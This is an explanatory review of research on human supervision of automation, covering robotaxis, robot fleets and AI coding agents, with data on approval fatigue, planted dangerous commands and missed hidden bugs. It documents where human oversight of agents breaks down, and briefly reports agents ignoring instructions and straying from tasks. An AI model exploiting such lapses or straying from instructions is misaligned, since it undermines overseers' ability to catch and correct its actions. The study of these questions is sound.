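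In this case, much depended on one person's attention. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. About five months before the crash, Uber had also begun testing with one operator in each car instead of two.

### Remote staff who wait for a request

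Robotaxis have no operator on board, but the companies that run them employ people who can advise a car remotely. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had about 70 of these staff on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided more than 400,000 rides a week (Waymo, 2026). That is about 43 vehicles per person on duty and 34 rides for each hour a person works.

Nobody could watch 43 cars closely. Waymo's remote assistance workers respond when a car requests help and do not passively monitor live video, according to Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Congress it had never used them to drive its robotaxis on US roads.

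Under this arrangement, the automation determines when a person should look. This saves a great deal of attention, but the car has to detect that it needs help. Uber's test car did not detect the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond to a request. Newer systems may be much better at detecting when they need help, but the number of requests would not show this because it leaves out the times when a car should have requested help and did not.

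In 2026 US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Little is known about how attentive the remote staff who assist driverless trucks are. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes the rules at Aurora, which runs such trucks. Its remote staff work 12-hour day or night shifts and must leave their workstations during breaks. The company restricts personal devices and irrelevant conversation in the room. Aurora records every session in which staff help a truck, so it could measure how quickly and accurately they respond, but Interiano gives no results and does not say how many trucks each person handles.

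A self-driving car that asks a person for help may get bad advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey described a case in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The worker may have been distracted, seen an outdated picture or misunderstood the rule. The companies had told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

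### What users of AI agents say about checking

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out a task with little guidance, for example by writing and testing a program. Its user can watch it work, check the result afterwards, or do neither.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched their agents work. They set limits beforehand, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, and reviewed the code afterwards. They also broke their projects into small tasks that an agent could finish quickly, which left little to watch. Measuring their supervision by the minutes they spent watching would therefore greatly understate it.

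The developers reviewed the agent's code more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. Most developers took shortcuts by reading the agent's plan instead of its code, treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimming the output for anything odd.

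Reading an agent's plan, like checking the delivery robot's plan, works only if the agent follows it. One of these developers complained that agents sometimes ignored instructions and strayed from the task. Tests are also limited, because they reveal only the mistakes that someone thought to test for.

Some developers also trusted the agent most when they knew least about the subject, for example when it used an unfamiliar code library. This is understandable, because people gain little from checking work if they can't recognise a mistake. But an agent may then get the least scrutiny where its user is least able to fix what goes wrong.

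Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the results, and that most participants had little reason to worry about the cost of running agents. People who delegate longer tasks may also have more reason to check on the agent while it works.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, spoke to a broader group of 12 students and professionals. These users checked less when they were in a hurry, bored by the task or confident in the AI, or when little was at stake. One said that once a system was doing a good job, she could "offload this". While an agent worked, one user did something else and came back to inspect the result, and another watched YouTube.

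Most of these influences match quantities in the square-root rule. Time pressure makes the time spent on each look more valuable, high stakes make a missed failure more harmful, and confidence lowers the failure rate the user expects. The users changed their checking in the right direction according to the rule, but the interviews can't show whether they changed it by the right amount.

A more basic problem is that people can describe only the lapses they know about. Some participants said they had chosen not to check. Others did not realise they had stopped checking until something went wrong, such as when an AI cited an article that did not exist. If nobody had looked for the article, the lapse would have gone unreported. The researchers also asked specifically about occasions when people had accepted output without careful checking, so the answers do not show how common this is.

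### What usage records add

Usage records do not depend on people's memories of what they did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people used Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users could also interrupt it while it was working.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
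|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approved all actions automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. In the table, "newer" means fewer than 50 sessions for automatic approval and about 10 for interruptions. The figure of over 40 per cent is for users with 750 sessions.

Experienced users both used automatic approval more and interrupted more. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but part of the increase in interruptions may result from automatic approval itself, because users who have switched approvals off can no longer refuse a bad action before it happens and can only interrupt.

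An interruption also doesn't prove that the user was watching closely. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent. In another 17 per cent, they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user could notice after returning from a break.

The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so a user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from their first week. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show how much each changed.

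Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions could have fallen because the agent needed less help or because staff let more mistakes through. The published figures don't include mistakes in work that staff had accepted.

### Planting mistakes

Counting overlooked failures requires knowing where they are, so one test planted them deliberately. Anthropic reported it in August 2026, when it announced that Claude Code would stop asking most users for permission by default. In the new "auto mode", a separate automated check reviews each action and blocks the risky ones.

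According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97 per cent of permission requests. The company suggests that many were clicking without reading. The figure alone doesn't show this, because a careful reader would approve at least as many if 97 per cent of requests were harmless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposed, so they did read some of what it showed them, though people can reject a plan because they prefer another.

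The planted test is much stronger evidence. A research company hired 1,053 people to do programming work with the agent, without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6 per cent) refused it. The automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

Anthropic used the test as part of its case for changing its own product. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which made carelessness more likely, and someone working on a company's live database might read more carefully. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure false alarms, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 per cent.

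Dissanayake and colleagues planted subtler mistakes. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a mistake that the supplied tests did not catch. One program was meant to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Participants knew that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

They fixed the hidden mistake in only 28 of 71 cases. The table shows where the others went wrong.

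| Stage reached | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the mistake | 35 |
| Recognised the mistake | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more mistakes without going through all these stages. Measuring oversight by whether people did any extra checking would give a rate of 92 per cent, but they fixed only 39 per cent of the mistakes. Many reran an example they already had or asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases, they had the evidence in front of them but did not see what it meant, as also happened in the space-capsule experiments.

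Participants were usually confident even when they missed a mistake, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of those cases. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indication of whether they had caught a mistake. Among the 16 people who caught one hidden mistake and missed the other, the thoroughness rating averaged 0.93 points higher for the one they caught.

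### Good performance or fatigue

People may check a system less because it has proved reliable, or for reasons unrelated to its performance, such as hurry, boredom or irritation with constant requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people approve many requests and stop paying close attention. Checking less is sensible if there is good evidence that the system is reliable, but a tired reviewer will approve a bad agent's requests as readily as a good one's.

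In the planted test, people refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, but 50 harmless requests are also evidence that the agent is safe. If a tester's earlier experience amounts to 100 requests, one of them dangerous, 50 more harmless ones should lower the estimated risk from one in 100 to one in 150. That is a drop of a third, much smaller than the drop in refusals. A tester with no earlier experience could reasonably lower the estimate much further. People who got through 50 requests may also have been faster and less careful from the beginning. Even early in the session, testers missed five out of six dangerous commands, which neither fatigue nor a long run of harmless requests can explain.

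The field data are just as ambiguous. The Volvo drivers in groups A and B may have learned that the system worked well, or the novelty of being in a study may have worn off. Users who switch on automatic approval may trust the agent or may dislike being interrupted. According to Anthropic, fatigue with permission requests was pushing engineers at the payroll company Gusto towards switching the checks off completely.

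Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint that people's checking can depend too much on an agent's latest result. When a hidden mistake came right after the agent had visibly failed a task, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent completed one task successfully in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. One success is weak evidence that an agent has become reliable, so such a steep drop would be hard to justify. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others.

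An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving everyone the same number of requests but letting some people see the agent make more mistakes. If checking declined equally in both groups, the agent's record could not be the reason. Companies could also compare checking late in the day with checking the next morning, because fatigue should fade overnight while a belief that the agent is reliable should last. They would need to measure how carefully people read each request, perhaps by how long it stayed on the screen, because the approval rate barely changes when almost every request is harmless. Claude Code's records will become less useful for this, because since August 2026 most new users no longer see a request for each action.

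## Interface designs for supervising robots and how they have been tested

Claude Code's automated check took over a job that its users were doing badly. Most designs for supervising robots instead leave the job with a person and aim to use their attention better. Some indicate how long to watch or when to look, and others change how much of the work the supervisor does by hand.

### Advice on how long to watch

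The simplest design is software that recommends what share of the time to monitor the robot. The students in Zahedi and colleagues' second experiment followed such advice fairly closely, but the researchers had chosen the threshold themselves, and real software would have to calculate it.

For a robot that gets stuck at random, a rough estimate of the failure rate is enough. Under the square-root rule, an estimate four times too high or too low raises the total loss by only a quarter.

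Errors in the software's estimates matter more when the robot takes its supervisor into account in choosing a plan. The software needs estimates of the cost of each plan, the penalty the robot faces when someone stops it, and how likely the supervisor is to notice the risky plan. Suppose the software assumes a penalty of 20 for failing to deliver and recommends watching for 20 minutes an hour. The table shows what happens to a student who follows this advice if the penalty is actually 10 per cent lower or higher.

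| True penalty | Minutes of watching needed | Plan the robot chooses | Student's average cost | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 23.2 | Risky | 16.5 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 19.7 | Safe | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 22 | 17.0 | Safe | 2.7 | 2.3 |

With this much uncertainty, software should recommend 24 minutes, and the student would lose only about half a point more. But anyone who knows the penalty this precisely probably has access to the robot's planner and could raise the penalty instead. The advice would be most useful to customers who rent the robot and can't change its software, and they would depend on the rental company for the figures.

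### Robots that ask for help

A robot that can detect when it is having difficulty can ask for attention when it needs it, whereas a recommended share of attention doesn't tell the supervisor when to look. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) studied when a robot should ask for help if its supervisor is also busy with another task.

Eleven college students supervised a simulated robot that collected items from grocery shelves. At the same time, they had to keep a cursor inside a moving ball. The robot succeeded with 96 per cent of easy items and 75 per cent of items behind an obstacle. In each of 60 trials, it either tried to collect the item or asked the student to collect it with a joystick. The student could interrupt an attempt and take over.

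A successful attempt earned 3 points and a failed one lost 4. A request for help earned 1 point and an interruption earned nothing. An attempt on an obstructed item was therefore worth an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points if the student did not interrupt it. Interrupting made sense only if the student could see that the attempt was more than 43 per cent likely to fail.

After each trial, students rated their trust in the robot from 0 to 10. Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted a model in which trust after a trial is 0.92 times the trust before it, plus an amount that depends on what happened in the trial, plus random noise.

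| Event | Easy item | Obstructed item |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | +0.76 | +0.78 |
| Robot fails | −0.38 | −0.43 |
| Robot asks for help | +0.26 | +0.52 |
| Student interrupts | −0.12 | −0.12 |

They conclude that a robot can repair and increase trust by asking for help. In their model, however, asking raises trust only if trust is already below 6.5 for an obstructed item or below 3.25 for an easy one. If trust is 7, close to the average rating, asking for help with an obstructed item leaves it almost unchanged at 6.96, and asking for help with an easy item lowers it to 6.70.

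The model's other variable is engagement in the ball-tracking task, which closely follows the tracking score. An engagement of 8 corresponds to a score of about 80 per cent. With trust T and engagement G, the chance that a student leaves the robot alone with an obstructed item is

1 / (1 + e^−(0.20T + 0.40G − 2.7)).

This gives 87 per cent when trust is 7 and engagement is 8. It falls to 79 per cent if trust drops to 4, and to 67 per cent if trust stays at 7 but engagement drops to 5. Leaving out the points for tracking, the robot does better by attempting the task than by asking for help only if the chance that the supervisor will not interrupt is above 80 per cent. A robot should therefore ask for help when its supervisor is likely to interrupt anyway.

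Mangalindan and Srivastava's software makes a similar calculation five trials ahead. It never requests help with easy items, and requests it with obstructed ones only when engagement is below 5 or trust is low. It estimates both from the student's tracking and interruptions, so the student doesn't have to fill in a questionnaire while working.

Five people then worked with this robot and with one that never asked for help, for 30 trials each. The median score was 65.75 with the help-seeking robot and 57 with the other, and interruptions fell from 23 to 16. The researchers report no significance test, and the difference could easily be luck. Changing one success to a failure shifts the score by 7 points, and with 15 obstructed items, chance alone would typically move a person's score by about 12. Interruptions were also bound to fall somewhat, because a robot that asks for help makes fewer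 attempts that people could interrupt.

The experiment can't show whether modelling trust and engagement works better than a simple rule, such as asking for help with every obstructed item, because the comparison robot never asked for help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) did compare a learned policy with a simple rule. Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a real four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking the labels it gave to objects in its photographs. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions. In one, the robot gave no alerts, and in another, it gave an alert if it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds. In the third, it used a policy trained on 134 simulated missions to ask for help when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person's help was likely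 to be useful.

| | No alerts | Simple rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload rating | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust rating | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the learned policy, the robot explored significantly more (14 per cent) than with the simple rule, and participants reported a significantly lower workload. Alerts that led to nothing fell from about nine per session to four. Trust did not differ significantly, so supervisors can benefit from better-timed requests without trusting the robot more.

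The published measures do not include how well participants checked the photographs. The lower workload suggests that they had more attention to spare, but it does not show whether they used it for the other task. Like Waymo's cars, the robot could ask for help only with problems it detected. It would not ask, for example, if it carried the wrong parcel to the right office without detecting the mistake.

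### Handing the task back for ten minutes

Supervisors who wait for requests may get worse at catching failures that the automation doesn't report. Adaptive task allocation is meant to prevent this by sometimes returning an automated task to the supervisor. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this approach with the same kind of flight simulation as the complacency experiments.

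Participants completed three 30-minute sessions. Every group was poor at detecting automation failures for the first 40 minutes. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine gauges from the automation for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. After the automation resumed, both groups caught significantly more of its failures than people who had used automation throughout.

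The ten minutes of manual control may have helped by giving people practice, or by showing them how often the gauges went wrong. In Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment, regular periods of unreliable automation seemed to have a similar effect without any manual control. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving one group ten minutes of manual control and another group ten minutes of unreliable automation.

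People who take over the gauges have less attention for steering and fuel. Returning the task only to those who monitor badly avoids this problem for the others, but it requires knowing which failures each person has missed. That information is available in a simulator, whereas in real use a failure that neither the automation nor the supervisor noticed usually goes unrecorded.

### Alarms, false alarms and reminders

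An alarm's usefulness depends partly on how easily it goes off. Onnasch and colleagues note that designers usually make alarms very sensitive because missing a real failure tends to be worse than a false alarm. When failures are rare, most alarms from such a system are false. The table uses invented figures for a robot that fails in 100 of 10,000 deliveries.

| Alarm setting | Failures signalled | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
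|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| More sensitive | 99 | 1,485 | 6% |

The more sensitive setting signals four more failures and adds 990 false alarms. If the supervisor responds to 90 per cent of alarms at the less sensitive setting, the more sensitive one is an improvement only if the supervisor responds to more than 86 per cent of its alarms. Supervisors may not respond that often. According to studies reviewed by Onnasch and colleagues, people respond more slowly when they know that many alarms are false, and in extreme cases they stop responding.

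Supervisors may ignore alarms because they have learned that most are false, which is partly reasonable. They may also respond less just because they have heard the same signal many times, which is called habituation. A more accurate alarm would solve the first problem, but it would help with habituation only by going off less often.

Attention reminders prompt people to watch even when nothing seems wrong. Drivers could dismiss Tesla's reminder by nudging the wheel. A better reminder would require something only an attentive person could do. For example, the delivery robot could ask the student which items are on its tray. But each question would take time away from grading, and the student might learn to glance at the tray only when a question appeared.

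### Recording what draws an operator's eyes

Designers also need to know what attracts a supervisor's attention. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) describe Attune, a tool for finding this out before a company deploys a group of robots. An operator watches video from two robots while an eye tracker records the operator's gaze. Attune then replays some of the moments when the operator looked from one view to another, and the operator explains each shift. A language model groups the explanations into patterns, such as looking away when a robot finishes gripping something, and the operator corrects the patterns.

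Zhou and colleagues showed twelve people with no experience of the tool eight minutes each of recorded video of robots in a kitchen, living room or hallway. They then calculated how strongly each robot activity drew viewers' gaze away from the other robot. If a robot gripped objects for 10 per cent of the time but received 20 per cent of the looks during that time, gripping would score 2. Fine hand movements and purposeful actions scored above 1, while driving and standing idle scored below 1.

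This could be a problem for supervision, because a robot that has stopped may be the one that needs help. One participant reported getting bored when a robot was stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to find something new. A designer could make a stuck robot move its arm or flash a light, but the study did not test this.

The individual profiles are also uncertain. Participants watched different videos and had to talk to the robots as they watched, which may have influenced where they looked. They gave their explanations afterwards, and one person could not tell whether the replay had restored a memory or created a false one. Participants had no competing task and could not step in. A test of the tool's practical value would need to measure whether operators catch more problems after a designer has used their profiles to change the robots' behaviour.

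### How many robots one person can supervise

Someone supervising several robots must divide their attention among the robots as well as any other work. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* gives a way to estimate how many robots one person can handle.

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without human attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working well again. Let these be NT and IT. Each robot needs IT minutes of attention in every cycle of NT + IT minutes, so N robots need N × IT minutes. The supervisor can keep up if this is no longer than the cycle:

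N × IT ≤ NT + IT, so N ≤ NT/IT + 1.

If a delivery robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can handle 9/1 + 1 = 10 robots. The added 1 is the robot that the supervisor is helping while the others work. A student who wants to spend half the time grading can handle five robots.

Waymo has about 43 cars for each remote worker on duty, so by this formula the average car must need less than roughly 1.4 minutes of help an hour.

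Neglect time depends on more than the robot's ability. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to run into trouble, so slowing a robot down increases its neglect time without making the robot more useful. Supervisors who distrust a robot also step in sooner, which shortens the neglect time that researchers measure.

The formula can give very large estimates for recent robots. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot practised a task with a disk for 2,472 seconds and needed only 21 seconds of help, so the formula implies that one person could handle well over 100 such robots. For a test-tube task, which needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365, it implies 33. The paper more modestly estimates that ten robots would take up 8.5 per cent of one person's time on the disk task and 30.8 per cent on the test-tube task. It warns that these averages do not limit how many alerts could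 occur at once or how long the waits could be.

In practice, the numbers have been lower. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how many robots people could control. Their simulated search teams gained little from having more than about eight robots, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). Factors other than human attention can also limit team size. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) describes a team that normally used four to six robots in an underground exploration contest. Its interface could have handled more, but the robots' radio links might not have.

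### Waiting, noticing and switching

The formula assumes robots take turns needing help, but real robots sometimes need it at the same time, and then one has to wait. The table applies a standard queueing model to robots that average nine minutes of running and one minute of needing help, with both times varying at random. The model assumes the supervisor notices every problem immediately.

| Robots | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Robots working, on average | Average wait for help |
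|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 4.3 | 0.5 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 7.5 | 2.0 minutes |
| 15 | 98% | 8.8 | 5.3 minutes |

If ten robots took perfect turns needing the supervisor's attention, nine would be working at any time. If they needed it at random times, an average of 7.5 would be working. Going from ten robots to fifteen adds only 1.3 working robots on average and leaves the supervisor almost no time for anything else.

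Supervisors don't notice every problem immediately. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people to supervise four simulated military drones during two half-hour missions. Drones spent an average of 35 seconds waiting while the operator dealt with another drone, and 264 seconds because the operator apparently had not noticed a problem. The researchers inferred that an operator had not noticed whenever a drone needed attention and the operator was doing nothing, so they may have misclassified some silent thinking.

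Each participant used one of four versions of the software, so only three people tested each. One version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested how to reschedule them. In the harder mission, its users spent so much time improving the schedule that they neglected drones that needed help. Another version armed and fired the drones' weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, but its users still overlooked problems.

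Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting time, WT, to the interaction time:

N = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

This lowered their estimates of how many drones one person could control by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the software. The correction may be too severe, because a waiting robot does not occupy the supervisor. For the delivery robots, a two-minute wait reduces the estimate from ten robots to 9/3 + 1 = 4, although in the queueing model 7.5 of the ten are still working when waits are that long. The corrected formula is more useful for warning that robots may sit idle than for setting a limit on the supervisor's workload.

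Switching between robots takes up the supervisor's time, but Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this time separately because mouse clicks don't show when a person has understood a new situation. If the student needs an extra half minute to work out what each delivery robot was doing, the original formula gives seven robots instead of ten. With ten robots, the average number working falls to 5.7 and the average wait rises to over five minutes. Slightly reducing the time it takes to understand a robot's situation could therefore help more than adding a robot.

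### Choosing which robot to help next

Software can also reduce waiting by deciding the order in which robots get help. Suppose one robot needs one minute of help and another needs five. Helping the quick one first keeps the robots out of action for a total of 1 + 6 = 7 minutes, compared with 5 + 6 = 11 if the slow one goes first. If the jobs take equally long, the most important should come first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) applies this rule to questions from AI agents when only the person can answer them and the agents have no other work to do.

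*Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* (2022) presents a method for computing such schedules for larger teams and tests it in numerical simulations. Simulations can show that a schedule is efficient, but they can't show whether people work well when following it.

*Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, reports two experiments in which people searched a simulated building for victims through robots' cameras and freed any robots that failed. In the first experiment, 30 people supervised six robots under three conditions: no alarms, all alarms shown at once, or one alarm shown at a time in order of arrival. Every failure took about the same effort to fix, so the order in which people fixed them should not have mattered.

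Over a 15-minute session, the delays before people attended to failed robots added up to 1,210 seconds without alarms and 933 seconds when people saw all the alarms. When they saw one alarm at a time, the total was 1,120 seconds, which was not clearly better than with no alarms. The alarms did not help people find more victims or search a larger area.

In the second experiment, 30 people supervised eight robots whose failures took different amounts of time to fix. The table compares free choice with two systems that showed one alarm at a time.

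| | All alarms, free choice | Quickest repair first | Order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures fixed | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims seen on camera but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |

People who freely chose which robot to repair made at least as many repairs as those shown the quickest repair first, although showing the quickest first should have produced the most. Those who chose freely overlooked more victims, perhaps because choosing a robot took attention away from the search. The total number of victims found did not differ significantly between conditions.

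*Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) concluded from this second experiment that software can schedule an operator's attention effectively, because the quickest-first system was never the worst on any measure. Looking at both experiments together, Lewis and colleagues concluded instead that directing people to a particular robot made them less efficient. The data support only the narrower claim that quickest-first is better than order of arrival when software shows one alarm at a time, and that neither clearly beats letting people choose.

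One possible reason is that a forced choice makes switching harder. Someone who picks the next robot may already know where it is, while someone sent to it has to find it on the map. *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, a later analysis, argues that decision aids can fail because people have trouble following the guidance in the form they receive it. A system could avoid some of this difficulty by showing all the alarms and highlighting the recommended one.

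Another option is to add a second person, though this takes up that person's attention too. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), 20 people worked in pairs with a nursing robot, one beside it and the other at a remote screen. Software that adaptively divided the robot's failures between them significantly shortened the total task time.

### Breaks, rotation and separate overseers

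Some remedies change the supervisor's job rather than the interface. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the skills oversight requires. They draw on earlier research to recommend measures for organisations, but do not test those measures together.

Enforced breaks have the most direct experimental support, although some breaks in the vigilance experiments did not restore detection. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. The ten minutes of manual control in Parasuraman's experiment are a laboratory version of the second kind of rotation, but they don't show how often people should rotate over weeks of real work. Mitchell and colleagues also propose dividing long or high-stakes jobs into shifts, but at each handover the new supervisor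 would have to spend time learning what the system has been doing.

Another proposal is to plant known mistakes in an agent's work and give supervisors who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands showed that planted mistakes can measure oversight, but it did not test whether they improve it. They might improve it, because people have more reason to look when mistakes are more frequent. A useful measurement needs several planted mistakes. A supervisor who normally catches 60 per cent of mistakes has an 8 per cent chance of catching five out of five, while one who normally catches 90 per cent has only a 59 per cent chance.

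Organisations could also track whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance.

Their last group of measures concerns incentives. They propose that the person who oversees an AI system should not benefit when its work is approved, and that employers should drop targets that reward volume over scrutiny. The typing experiments by Farmer and colleagues support the general idea that people check more when the penalty for a miss is larger, but did not test separate roles. In the delivery example, a student paid a bonus for each completed delivery would lose money by stopping the robot when it loaded both items on one tray. Paying someone else to make that decision would remove the conflict, but that person would need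 enough time to watch the tray and the authority to stop the robot.
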